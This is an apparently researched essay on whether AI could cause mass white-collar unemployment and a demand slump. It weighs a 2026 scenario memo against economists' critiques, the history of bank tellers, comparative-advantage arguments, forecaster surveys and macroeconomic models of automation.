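This weakens the banks' argument, because they assume that technology in general creates new jobs. According to MIT News, automation reduced employment more than twice as strongly between 1980 and 2018 as between 1940 and 1980, and since 1980 technology has replaced more American jobs than it has created. Autor and colleagues write that automation "may be pulling ahead in this race", but they call this tentative because similarity between texts is a crude measure of how strongly an invention affects a job.

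The kind of new work also changed. Until 1980, much of it was in middle-wage factory and office jobs, but since then it has been mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. Many of those professions are white-collar jobs that AI replaces in the scenario, which would make the main recent source of good new jobs the most threatened.

New work also depends on demand. Competition from Chinese imports slowed the arrival of new job titles in the occupations it hurt, while population changes that raised demand for an occupation's services sped it up. If the displacement spiral cut spending, it would therefore slow the creation of the jobs that are supposed to end it. Government spending may help create new work. By 1950, the share of workers in new titles was 0.35 percentage points higher in counties where the government had paid for large factories during the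 Second World War than in similar counties without them. That effect is small compared with the national share of 7.2%.

### New occupations in 2026

The census index can't yet show which occupations recent AI has created, because the Census Bureau last updated it in 2018, though it has included "artificial intelligence specialist" since 2000. For now, most evidence on new occupations comes from companies and banks.

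Bank of America Institute's *Adaptability is the new job security* (2026) names two new jobs: prompt engineers, who write instructions for AI models, and AI trainers, who help improve what the models produce. The paper gives no figures for how many people do either job, and better AI could make both unnecessary. It also describes the "one person company", in which a single entrepreneur uses AI agents to run much of the business. The bank thinks such firms could add jobs because they are easy to start. But a one-person company that takes customers from a ten-person firm endangers more jobs than it creates.

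The clearest job gain is for electricians, an old trade. In *An AI jobs crisis we didn't see coming* (Hoffman, 2026), Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment company BlackRock, describes a dire shortage of skilled workers to build data centres. Electricians at one site in Texas earned more than $240,000 a year. BlackRock owns that data centre, so Fink has an interest in training more electricians, but the high pay is good evidence that the shortage is real. The United States will need about 300,000 more electricians over the next decade, according to *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about 3% of the jobs lost in the scenario, spread over a period four times as long.

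Bank of America's analysts expect AI to change far more jobs than it replaces. They cite estimates from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, that 13% of jobs worldwide could benefit from AI's help and 2.3% could be fully automated. In high-income countries, however, AI could fully automate 5.1% of jobs, not far below the 6% of employment that disappears in the scenario. The estimates date from 2025, and the bank warns that AI agents may make figures based on earlier models too low. When the bank surveyed its analysts who follow American companies, 52% expected AI to reduce staff numbers modestly and 42% expected no effect. This group therefore seems somewhat less optimistic than the bank's economists, although a modest reduction in staff is far less severe than the scenario's 10.2% unemployment.

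### Bank tellers after the cash machine

Bank of America, Albrecht and Citrini Research all tell the story of the cash machine, or ATM, and all stop before the end.

ATMs spread through American banks in the 1970s and 1980s and took over routine cash handling. Suppose a branch used to need twelve tellers and now needs eight. If banks open 50% more branches, they employ as many tellers as before.

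The usual account is that the number of tellers rose. The University of Michigan puts it at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 in 2010. But Fortune (2026) reports that teller employment was broadly stable from 1980 to 2010, which would place most of that growth before ATMs were common. The blog Conversable Economist (2015), citing data from the economist James Bessen, reports that the number held steady or rose slightly as ATMs arrived. ATMs therefore didn't eliminate tellers, but the evidence that they increased teller employment is thin. The American workforce grew over those decades, so a stable number of tellers was a shrinking share of it.

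The number of tellers fell after 2010. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* counts somewhat more than 340,000 remaining positions, nearly 30% fewer than in 2010, and reports that job advertisements have dropped by almost two-thirds. (Its figures imply fewer than 500,000 tellers in 2010, so it must count them differently from the University of Michigan.) The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number to fall a further 13% between 2025 and 2035. It projects about 26,800 openings a year, all to replace people who retire or move to other occupations.

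Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, explains that an ATM took over one of the teller's tasks inside a branch that customers still visited. Smartphones let customers deposit cheques and send money to friends from home, so they had less reason to visit at all. Oks calls this "paradigm replacement" and thinks it displaces workers, while automating single tasks does not.

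This fits parts of the scenario well. When an AI agent renews a household's insurance, nobody phones a call centre, and making its staff more productive would not save their jobs. An AI tool that drafts letters for the same staff is closer to an ATM. Firms in 2026 were using both kinds of AI, so the history of bank tellers can't show which will matter more.

The story of bank tellers is more reassuring about speed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects tellers, a standard example of a dying occupation, to lose 13% of their jobs in ten years, while office workers as a whole lose about 12% of theirs in 28 months in the scenario.

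### What comparative advantage guarantees

Albrecht's argument for new jobs doesn't depend on history. He thinks Citrini Research confuses being worse than AI at something with having no work to do. According to the principle of comparative advantage, a producer should make whatever requires it to give up the least other output, even if someone else is better at making everything.

In Albrecht's example, AI is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at caring for patients. The table measures output in hours of human work.

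| | Coding done in an hour | Care done in an hour | Coding given up for each unit of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An AI system that does one unit of care gives up ten units of coding, while a person gives up only one. People therefore have a comparative advantage in care, even though AI is better at it. Albrecht calls it a "mathematical necessity" that people have a comparative advantage in something, and he is right as long as the trade-offs differ between people and AI.

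But the pay could still be very low. Suppose an AI system costs $100 an hour to run and does as much care in that hour as ten people. No employer would then pay a human carer more than $10 an hour, or a human coder more than $1. If the system's running cost falls to $50, the highest wage for a carer drops to $5. The ratios in the table have not changed, so people still have a comparative advantage in care, but no one can legally hire them if that wage is below the minimum. A $5 wage would buy more if AI made other things cheaper, but rent depends partly on land, which AI can't produce.

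Albrecht accepts that wages may fall. Autor and colleagues warn more bluntly, in a footnote to their 2026 paper, that if machines can do every task, pay falls towards the cost of the machine, which "may not be a subsistence wage". They compare this with the economist Wassily Leontief's argument that people could become as unimportant to production as horses did after the tractor.

The example also assumes that AI is scarce. Giving up ten units of coding is a loss only if somebody wants them. Once firms have all the code they want, AI systems can move on to care with little loss. Limits on computing, which Flight used to argue for slow adoption, therefore also affect how much people can earn after adoption.

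Hiring people costs firms more than wages. Patel suggested in his interview with Imas that firms might eventually organise production around AI systems that work thousands of times faster than people. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, agreed that a person in such a process could slow it down or lower the quality of the whole product. If fitting a carer into an AI-run service cost $4 an hour, the highest wage in the example would fall from $10 to $6.

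Comparative advantage also doesn't show how long it takes a programmer to become a nurse, because the calculation compares one arrangement of workers with another and leaves out the training, the job search and the move to another city. Imas rejects the memo's claim that the economy would shrink, but grants that fast automation could leave many people out of work, and that they "may not find work very quickly".

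The memo's product manager found work that employers would still pay a person to do, at a quarter of her old salary, so she is not a counterexample to Albrecht's argument.

### If AI can do the new jobs too

Citrini Research responds to the historical evidence by arguing that AI keeps improving at whatever displaced workers turn to next. The same argument applies to retraining, since a worker may need years to learn a new skill, and by then AI may be able to do the same work. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson share some of this worry. They warned in a paper that technology designed purely for automation can make human expertise "less valuable and potentially superfluous".

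New work pays a premium because few people have the skills, and the premium fades as the skills spread. It is over 9% for technology-linked job titles added since 2000, about 4% for those added from 1980 to 2000, and roughly zero for those from the 1970s. If AI could learn new skills as soon as they became valuable, the premium might last only a few years or never appear.

Imas argues that even if AI could do every task, some goods and services would be worth more because a person provided them. He calls this part of the economy the relational sector. He tested the idea by asking people to bid real money for an art print. Those who believed an artist had made the only copy offered much more than those who believed AI had made it. Offers for the artist's print were much lower when there were 500 copies, but the number of copies made no difference to offers for the AI print. Imas concludes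 that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. He thinks this distinguishes people from horses, because once lorries could carry goods, nobody cared whether a horse had done the work.

He does not expect everyone to become a performer. A doctor, for example, fills in insurance forms, phones pharmacies and talks to patients. AI might take over everything except the conversation about the diagnosis, and patients might still pay more for a doctor who delivers the diagnosis in person.

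This argument is convincing for doctors and teachers, but less so for much of the office work in the scenario. Few customers care whether a person processed their insurance claim. The experiment with 500 copies also suggests people pay most for personal attention, which is hard to provide on a large scale. And in a slump, fewer customers could afford to pay extra for a human. Imas himself says economists lack the data to tell which jobs belong to the relational sector or how large a premium people would pay.

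Trammell doubts that the sector will grow large enough to keep most income in wages. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in 1400 who hears that machines will one day make food, tents and transport very cheap. The economist might predict that people would soon have enough of these and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented many other things to buy, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending. If AI keeps producing new things that people want, everyone whose work is valuable because a person does it could also end up with a tiny share.

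The two economists also discussed licensing and legal responsibility. A company pays a lawyer partly so that someone is responsible for mistakes, and the law reserves some professions for people. Trammell calls these protections transitional. He may be right, but the transition could easily last longer than the scenario's 28 months.

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in the working paper *We Won't Be Missed*, which Lichtenberg summarises. He assumes that AI will be able to do all human work and asks which work would be worth giving to it. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, is essential for growth, and in his model AI eventually does all of it. The economy can grow without more supplementary work, which includes hospitality, live performance, design and customer support. People may keep doing much of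 this work because computing has more valuable uses.

In this economy, a worker's pay equals the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. Restrepo calculates that average wages would be higher than before AI if computing and human skill were the only scarce resources. He argues that workers as a group couldn't end up worse off, because they could always withdraw and produce as they did before. But labour's share of income would approach zero, since the computing power available could eventually exceed that of all human brains by a factor of 10³⁶. Pay would no longer rise with the economy, and most income would go to the owners of computers.

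His argument that workers could withdraw is weaker than it sounds, because they would need land, buildings and machines that other people own. The argument is also about workers' total pay, so it could hold even if the product manager lost most of her salary and electricians gained more than she lost.

Customer support is also an awkward example for Restrepo. He expects AI to leave much of it alone in the long run, yet by Rajan's account it was one of the first things companies handed to AI. Computing was evidently cheap enough in 2026 to use on work that the economy could grow without. Wages depend heavily on whether it stays cheap. If each improvement in AI reduces the computing needed to replace a carer, the most she can earn also falls, unless computing gets more expensive. Patel pointed out that one widely used AI chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though there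 were much better chips and far more of them. That supports Restrepo's view that computing is too valuable to waste, but the amount needed for each task has been falling much faster than rents have risen.

Restrepo's model allows for two kinds of transition. If a shortage of computing power holds AI back, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other jobs. If AI advances in sudden leaps, people whose work it can't yet do get large temporary pay rises, while other people's wages drop abruptly. The scenario describes the second kind, and the electricians' pay in 2026 looks like an early sign of it.

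## How many economists thought the fears overblown

Surveys from 2026 show that the typical economist expected AI to change the economy gradually. Few predicted a large rise in unemployment, but most wouldn't rule one out. They were much less sure than press reports in the week after the memo suggested. Those reports made economists look united against it, but most of the people quoted worked for investment firms.

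### The first critics

Pierre Yared, the acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, called the memo "an interesting piece of science fiction", Claims Journal reported. He also objected to its accounting. In his view, AI will either raise production, income and spending together or fail to deliver on its promise. That leaves out the possibility the memo describes, in which the extra income goes to people who spend less of it.

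Gerard MacDonell, the founder of Front Harbor Macro Research, called the memo an "allegorical essay", according to Cingari's *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'* (2026). MacDonell relied on Say's law, as Cowen did. He added that the American economy was short of supply rather than demand, and that the Federal Reserve could still cut interest rates. Both points describe the economy in February 2026, while the memo's slump comes more than a year later.

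Ed Yardeni, who runs Yardeni Research, argued that AI makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. He added that language models sound intelligent but "don't have a clue about what words actually mean". Whether a model understands words is a poor guide to employment, because employers mainly care whether the work is good enough. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) cites an OpenAI test of tasks that take professionals seven hours on average. Expert judges rated a March 2026 model's work at least as good as a professional's in 83% of comparisons.

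Peter Williams of 22V Research looked at hiring, as Flight did, and found that white-collar job postings had stabilised after more than two years of weakness. Krishna Guha, head of central bank strategy at the investment bank Evercore, thought many jobs depend on human contact and that a shortage of energy would slow AI. He wrote that even if the technology developed as described in the memo, the economy would follow only under "extreme and improbable conditions". Salman Ahmed, head of macroeconomics at the fund manager Fidelity International, expected politicians to protect workers.

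Two other critics focused more on the memo's style. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank complained that it relied on narrative and emotion instead of evidence, but allowed that it might turn out to be right. Joachim Klement, a strategist in London, wrote that gloomy newsletters make more money than useful ones. This is a reason to be wary of gloomy newsletters in general, but it isn't evidence about unemployment.

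On 30 March Advisor Perspectives (2026) published another rebuttal based on the national accounts. It repeats, almost word for word, a question from Flight's note about whether Microsoft Office complemented office workers or substituted for them. The number of published rebuttals is therefore higher than the number of people who had worked through the problem independently.

All these critics worked in finance or for the White House. Reporters wanted reactions to a fall in share prices, so they called people who advise investors. The early coverage therefore can't show what most economists believed.

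### Forecasts from before the memo

A much better source is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and 14 co-authors. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy institutes), 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey ran from October 2025 to the end of February 2026, so most of the answers probably predate the memo.

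The survey asked which of three descriptions would best match AI in 2030.

- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid progress:** AI outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals, clerks and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory.

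AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. The descriptions specified what AI could do but not how widely firms would use it. On average, economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14%. They then forecast the economy based on their own expectations, and again assuming each of the three scenarios in turn. The table shows their median forecasts based on their own expectations and assuming rapid progress. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

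| | Recent level | 2030, own expectations | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth (five-year average) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | about 4% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 45.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

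Economists' own expectations are nothing like the memo's scenario, but their forecasts for rapid AI progress are closer to it than a comparison of unemployment rates suggests. Their median forecast for rapid progress was 6% unemployment, against the memo's 10.2%, but the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. If 59.1% of adults are in the labour force and 6% of those are unemployed, 55.6% of adults have jobs. For slow progress, the median forecasts were 61.5% and 5%, which means 58.4% have jobs. The difference is 7 to 8 million people. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but it suggests that economists who assumed very capable AI expected job losses about three quarters as large as the memo's 10.2 million, and about 18 months later.

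They disagreed with the memo much more about output. With rapid progress, they expected the economy to grow by 3.3% a year while those jobs disappeared, and they thought growth had a 90% chance of exceeding 1.2%. They also expected the labour share to fall about as far as it does in the memo, but by 2050 instead of 2028.

The economists most often justified their caution by citing electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of chips and power. Many therefore shared Rajan and Flight's view that adoption would be slow. The economists expected generative AI to assist with 10.1% of work hours in 2030. The share was 6.3% in the Real-Time Population Survey for the second quarter of 2026. At its recent pace it would reach nearly 11% by early 2030, so by this measure AI was spreading about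 as fast as they had predicted.

### What economists disagree about

Karger and colleagues tested a claim by another researcher, Cunningham, that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. They split the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread, into a part that comes from not knowing which scenario will happen and a part that remains within each scenario. If rapid progress has probability p, and growth with rapid progress differs from growth otherwise by d percentage points, the variance between scenarios is

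p(1 − p)d²

For growth up to 2030, p is 0.14 and d is about 0.9, so this comes to 0.1. 80% of the combined forecasts lie between 0.7% and 4.6%, which, if they follow a bell curve, implies a total variance of about 2.2. Uncertainty about AI progress therefore accounts for about 5% of the total variance. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a similar figure, 5.2%, from a summary of the paper. In that post, Cowen calls the survey the best set of estimates for some time to come.

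The method combines slow and moderate progress into one scenario, so it probably understates how much AI progress matters. Still, economists would disagree nearly as much about AI's effects even if everyone knew how good it would be in 2030. Krugman, Cowen and Albrecht accepted much of what the scenario assumed about the technology and argued about spending, so they were addressing the larger source of disagreement.

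AI experts gave similar forecasts for 2030 but were gloomier about 2050, when they expected rapid progress to bring unemployment of 8% and a labour share of 40%. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* describes a sharper divide, in which people who build AI expect it to eliminate many millions of jobs and people who study labour markets don't. This may be partly because the best-known people in the AI industry have unusual views. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had predicted that unemployment could reach 10 to 20% within five years, well above the median answer from AI experts.

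A serious weakness of the survey is that only 147 of the 4,866 economists and AI experts invited, or 3%, completed it. It took eight hours on average, so it probably attracted people with a special interest in AI or time to spare. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group the researchers called well known, which included Nobel Prize winners. The researchers adjusted the economists' results for experience and continent, but not for opinions they couldn't observe.

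### Taking the threat seriously

The New York Times covered the survey on 3 April, and the Oman Observer reprinted the article the next day as *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026). According to the article, most economists still saw little evidence that AI was disrupting the job market but had begun to accept that it soon might.

The two attitudes are compatible because a median forecast does not show unlikely disasters. An economist who gives rapid progress a one-in-seven chance can forecast 5% unemployment and still want Congress to prepare for something much worse. Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania thought AI had not yet affected the labour market but said, "I think it's coming". Alex Imas said the speed of change mattered most, since gradual change would leave time for new jobs to appear. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *The economist who was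 terrified of AI just found a rare reason* that Imas took the Citrini memo very seriously, unlike many of his peers.

The survey took place only once, so the evidence that economists had changed their minds comes from the newspaper's interviews. Imas said he had been sceptical until late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that could reason step by step. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, changed her view after trying Anthropic's Claude Code and finding that she no longer needed students for basic research. Others were less impressed by what AI could do. Martha Gimbel, who directs Yale's Budget Lab, pointed out that many hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have digitised them.

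The most direct evidence is a May poll of prominent American economists by the Clark Center at Chicago Booth, which asked whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. With answers weighted by confidence, a quarter disagreed, fewer than 10% agreed and almost two thirds were uncertain, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026). Eric Maskin of Harvard expected AI to eliminate many jobs but wrote that nobody yet knew how many it would create.

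The panel was more pessimistic about pay. More than half agreed that AI would reduce the earning power of substantial numbers of highly skilled workers, and only 13% disagreed. This matters because the scenario's fall in the labour share requires large pay cuts as well as layoffs. Daron Acemoglu, who was uncertain, saw little evidence outside coding that AI was affecting skilled workers. He thought that those it displaced might take jobs from less skilled people, as the memo's product manager does when she starts driving for Uber.

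### Opinion from May to November

Cowen still held this view in May. "AI will not bring mass unemployment", he told a conference in New York, according to Lichtenberg's *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (2026). He expected AI to raise annual growth only from 2% to 2.5%, because government, universities, health care and charities make up 40 to 50% of the economy and would be very slow to adjust. But he thought that Manhattan lawyers, consultants and finance partners, much the same people as in the memo, might lose out, and that losing status would hurt them more than losing income. In June, the economist Julius Probst called unemployment of 10.2% "extremely unrealistic".

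In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Peter McCrory, summarising 18 months of the company's economic research, saw no significant impact on American jobs so far. A month earlier Amodei, also of Anthropic, had argued that lasting job losses might be inherent to the technology. Both could be right, since Amodei was describing the future.

Also in July, Stanford's digital economy lab released an open letter that named "large-scale job displacement" as one of AI's risks. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including 16 Nobel prize winners, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). The four-sentence letter doesn't estimate how likely such displacement is. But many prominent economists considered the danger worth a public warning, which is evidence against the idea that the profession had dismissed it.

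The gloomiest forecast of the autumn came from Egan-Jones, a small credit rating firm. Landymore (2026) reported in *Credit Rating Firm Says the Economy Is About to Be Obliterated* that the firm described the "complete disruption of the economy" as "all but certain" in a commentary called "It's Over". The firm thought the latest models had become good and fast enough for widespread use. It expected lower profits at companies that sell expertise by the hour, lower returns for venture capital, and short-term pressure on house prices as people lost screen-based jobs. That pressure resembles the mortgage crisis in the last stage of the memo's scenario, but it is much milder.

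Two weeks later, Guy Berger, a labour economist, took almost the opposite view. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Berger (2026) was "reasonably confident" that AI would not cause persistent mass unemployment, though he expected unpleasant disruption and falling pay for some workers. He defined persistent mass unemployment as unemployment at least as bad as in 2009 to 2013 and lasting longer. The memo's scenario would not yet meet that definition, because its recession is only about a year old in June 2028. An economist could therefore share Berger's confidence and still expect a slump of the memo's size, as long as it ended within a few years.

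Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs estimated in October that AI could displace one worker in 11 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). That is about 15 million people, although many of them could find other work. Briggs also found that companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns, as Rajan suspected. In November the bank's economists expected nearly full employment to last through 2027, before "AI displacement begins to have a larger impact in subsequent years" (Cameron, 2026, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*). In the memo's scenario, the economy has already been in recession for months by then.

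### Furman's warning

Jason Furman of Harvard, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, started an argument in late October by saying he would rather have current AI systems than 20 of the council's staff. Several veterans of economic policy objected, as Irwin reported in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (2026). Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, replied on 1 November that he might have understated the case. He thought about ten people with AI could do most of what the council's staff of 35 had done. He worried that "unrealistic denials of risks and tradeoffs" would keep people from facing the problem honestly.

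Furman based this on tasks he had done himself. As a junior staffer under President Clinton, he analysed data and drafted memos and speeches, and he believes AI could do 95% of that work with senior guidance. As chair, he mostly attended meetings, briefed the president and testified to Congress, which AI can't do. He thinks junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House office, are safer than many senior economists at his old council because the junior staff run meetings and build coalitions.

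A cut from 35 people to ten is a loss of 71%. If about one office in six shrank that much and the rest stayed the same, white-collar employment would fall by one eighth, as it does in the memo. Furman doesn't predict this, and he compares the two White House offices to warn against generalising from one of them. He also distinguishes what AI could replace from what it should replace. But Furman had once run the same office that Yared was running when Yared called the memo science fiction, and Furman thought AI could already do most of that office's work.

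### The alarmed, the patient and the excited

In a paper the Carnegie Endowment published in April, Teddy Tawil sorts opinions on AI and jobs into three groups. The alarmed expect AI to replace much white-collar labour within about a decade. The patient expect it to change work gradually over several decades. The excited expect it to create more work than it eliminates. The groups disagree about how fast AI will improve and spread through firms, and how quickly new jobs will appear.

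Egan-Jones and Amodei are alarmed. The memo describes the outcome they fear, but on a shorter timetable, and Citrini Research didn't present it as the likely one. Rajan, Flight, Berger and the median economist in Karger's survey are patient, and Tawil uses that survey to explain the patient view. Bank of America's economists and Yardeni are excited. Tawil also places David Autor in this group, but as a conditional optimist who thinks the result depends on how society uses AI. Furman is harder to place because he is alarmed about certain offices but doesn't forecast a collapse in the demand for labour.

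The classification is about jobs, so it works less well for Krugman, MacDonell and Yared, who argued mainly about spending. Tawil comes closest to their question when he asks where the gains from AI would go. The alarmed expect companies to reinvest them in more automation, while the excited expect people to spend them on services such as hospitality and personal training. But someone can be alarmed about jobs and still reject the displacement spiral, as the economists in Karger's survey did when they assumed rapid progress and forecast both millions of lost jobs and faster growth.

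Both the alarmed camp and the patient camp could point to tests of AI from March 2026. OpenAI's test, which showed an 83% success rate, supported the alarmed camp. The patient camp preferred the Remote Labor Index, in which the best AI system matched human quality on only 4.17% of freelance projects that take a person several days. Tawil notes that both camps could be right in turn. Slow adoption might prove the patient camp right for several years, until a research breakthrough caused the sudden change that the alarmed camp expects.

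Economists agreed more about how governments should respond. In Karger's survey, 72% supported retraining for displaced workers, and 62% supported unemployment benefits worth 75% of a worker's old salary for up to 18 months. But they gave none of the six policies in the survey more than a 15% chance of adoption by the end of 2026. Ahmed's trust in politicians therefore looks optimistic, at least about how quickly they would act.

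The memo's product manager would receive $135,000 a year under the benefits plan, three times what she earns as a driver. The payments would last longer than the roughly 15 months from the start of the recession to the memo's final date. She and people like her could keep spending, which would weaken the displacement spiral. The economists still expected the plan to have no effect on growth, probably because few of them were forecasting a slump for it to soften.

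## Formal models: when automation causes a slump or high unemployment

Few of the economists in Karger's survey forecast a slump, but several models published in 2026 show what would have to go wrong to cause one. In these models, automation causes a slump fairly easily if interest rates stay where they are, and much less easily if the central bank can cut them. One model also produces the same labour share as the memo, and higher unemployment, in an economy growing by 15% a year.

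### How automation can shrink an economy

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, come closest to writing the scenario's logic as a standard economic model. The model has no foreign trade and two kinds of household. Workers, 90% of the population, spend everything they earn. The other 10% own the capital and value wealth for its own sake, so they save more of each extra dollar as they get richer.

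Production consists of many tasks, numbered from 0 to 1. Only people can do the tasks above a certain point, J. Either people or machines can do the tasks below it, and since machines are cheaper, firms automate all of those. Progress in AI raises J. Output is

Y = (aK / J)^J × (bL / (1 − J))^(1 − J)

where K is capital, L is labour, and a and b are their productivity on a single task. Capital then receives a share J of all income and workers receive 1 − J. If J rises from 0.40 to 0.43, the labour share falls from 60% to 57%.

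Total spending consists of what workers spend, (1 − J)Y, what owners consume and what firms invest. Firms produce only what they can sell, so

Y = (1 − J)Y + owners' consumption + investment

and therefore

J × Y = owners' consumption + investment.

Suppose the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) fixed. Firms could use more machines because they can automate more tasks, but they also expect weaker sales, and in the model these two effects cancel out. Investment stays the same, and so do owners' wealth and consumption. J × Y then can't change either, so if J rises, output has to fall:

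new output / old output = old J / new J

When the owners' share of output, J, rises from 0.40 to 0.43, output falls by 7%, even though the economy could produce 10% more at full employment. Owners' income does not change. Workers' total pay drops by about 12% because they get a smaller share of a smaller output.

This answers two of the informal objections to the memo. Markets in the model are perfectly competitive, so firms pass every cost saving on to customers, as Krugman and Rajan hoped. In Fornaro and Wolf's example, people who keep their jobs can buy 1.4% more with an hour's pay, but about 13% of jobs disappear, so total spending still falls.

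The firms that automate benefit from it. In the same example, a newly automated task costs about 23% less when machines do it, and firms that switch sell roughly a fifth more units. Firms that don't switch sell 7 or 8% less, because some of their customers have lost their wages. Fornaro and Wolf call this a paradox of productivity, since each firm's decision makes sense but together the decisions shrink the market they all sell to.

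The result depends heavily on the assumption that each task takes a fixed share of total spending, however cheap it becomes. Under that assumption, if AI cuts the cost of processing a claim by 90%, customers buy ten times as much processing, and the owners of the machines collect as much as the clerks did. If customers instead bought only a little more processing and spent the rest of their savings on nursing or house repairs, the labour share would fall by less.

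The model also leaves out the memo's displacement spiral. J rises because technology improves, and weak sales don't push firms to automate more. Output falls to a lower level and stays there. Fornaro and Wolf therefore support the claim that automation can cause a slump, but not that the slump would keep making itself worse.

In their illustrative example, the labour share falls by only three points. With the same equations and a passive central bank, a ten-point fall like the memo's would eliminate more than a third of all jobs. The memo's unemployment rate is only 10.2%, which in this model is consistent with a ten-point fall only if lower interest rates or government spending prevented most of the job losses.

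### What lower interest rates can and can't do

If the central bank instead cuts interest rates enough to keep everyone employed, the same advance in AI causes a boom. Investment rises first, as firms build the machines that automation requires. Workers' consumption falls at first but later rises above its old level, because their share of output falls from 60% to 57% while output grows by 10%.

The central bank can therefore prevent the slump, but it may have to accept some inflation. Automation reduces the demand for labour, so full employment requires lower real wages at first. Employers rarely cut pay, which means that prices have to rise instead. If wages in dollars stay fixed, the price level at full employment is

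P = W × L / ((1 − J) × potential output)

where W is the wage. Prices rise unless potential output grows fast enough to make up for the smaller labour share. A fall from 60% to 57% requires potential output to grow by 5.3%, and the memo's ten-point fall requires about 22%. Growth of that size takes years because firms first have to build the machines.

This puts a central bank in a harder position than a shortage of spending would. Fornaro and Wolf contrast their result with the view of Kevin Warsh, then a possible next chairman of the Federal Reserve, that AI would hold prices down. In their model, AI eventually does hold prices down, but prices jump first. A central bank that refused to tolerate the jump would have to keep interest rates high early on and accept higher unemployment.

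The other obstacle, the floor on interest rates, matters later. As Lisa Cook of the Federal Reserve had suggested, heavy investment at first raises the neutral rate, the one needed for full employment, and low spending by workers later pulls it below its original level. In Fornaro and Wolf's example, the real rate on bonds starts at 0.5% and can't go below zero. The new neutral rate in their equations is about −0.3%, so the central bank can't reach it, and both jobs and investment suffer.

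That trap exists mainly because the example starts half a point above the floor. A central bank with 2% inflation can push the real rate down to about −2%, which is more than enough to avoid the trap in that example. For a ten-point fall in the labour share, the same equations give a neutral rate of about −1.9%. The memo's shift in income is therefore close to the largest that interest rates alone could offset in this model, and with a lower starting rate or lower inflation, rate cuts would not be enough.

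The timing also counts against the memo. Its recession begins in the second quarter of 2027, while technology companies are still spending heavily on data centres. At that stage in the model, the neutral rate is still high and the central bank has room to cut. A slump that early would happen only if the central bank was slow to act or too worried about inflation. After the building boom, a slump could happen even if the central bank did everything it could.

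Fornaro and Wolf propose that the government help the central bank by paying part of firms' wage bills or cutting taxes on labour, with capital owners covering the cost. A 5% subsidy would raise labour's share of income from 57% back to 60%. Restoring the share that workers lose in the memo would take a subsidy of about 18% of the wage bill, or 10% of GDP. Wage subsidies and unemployment benefits both keep people spending, but wage subsidies also lower firms' costs, which restrains prices. At full employment, however, the extra consumption pushes up interest rates and crowds out investment.

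Fornaro and Wolf think economic policy may determine whether AI causes a slump or a boom. They do not say a slump is the most likely outcome.

### Owners who have had enough

In January, Imas had asked what it would take for advanced AI to make an economy shrink. He begins with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants at most ten of each a day. When machines take over the fishing, the workers can still pick coconuts, but once machines do that too, the workers earn nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200.

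In his model of a whole economy, households buy a basic amount regardless of their income and then spend a fraction of what they earn. The numbers in his example fit the formula

Y = B / (1 − m)

where B is basic consumption and m is the average propensity to consume. With his propensities of 0.9 for workers and 0.2 for owners, a labour share of 60% gives an m of 0.62. If B is 38, output is 100. AI then cuts the labour share to 5%, which lowers m to 0.235. Prices fall by 30%, but people already have most of what they want, so B rises only to 40. Output drops to about 52.

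The outcome depends on how much more people buy when prices fall. With the memo's labour shares, output holds steady if lower prices raise basic consumption by 17%. In Imas's own example, output grows even when workers earn nothing, provided lower prices more than double basic consumption.

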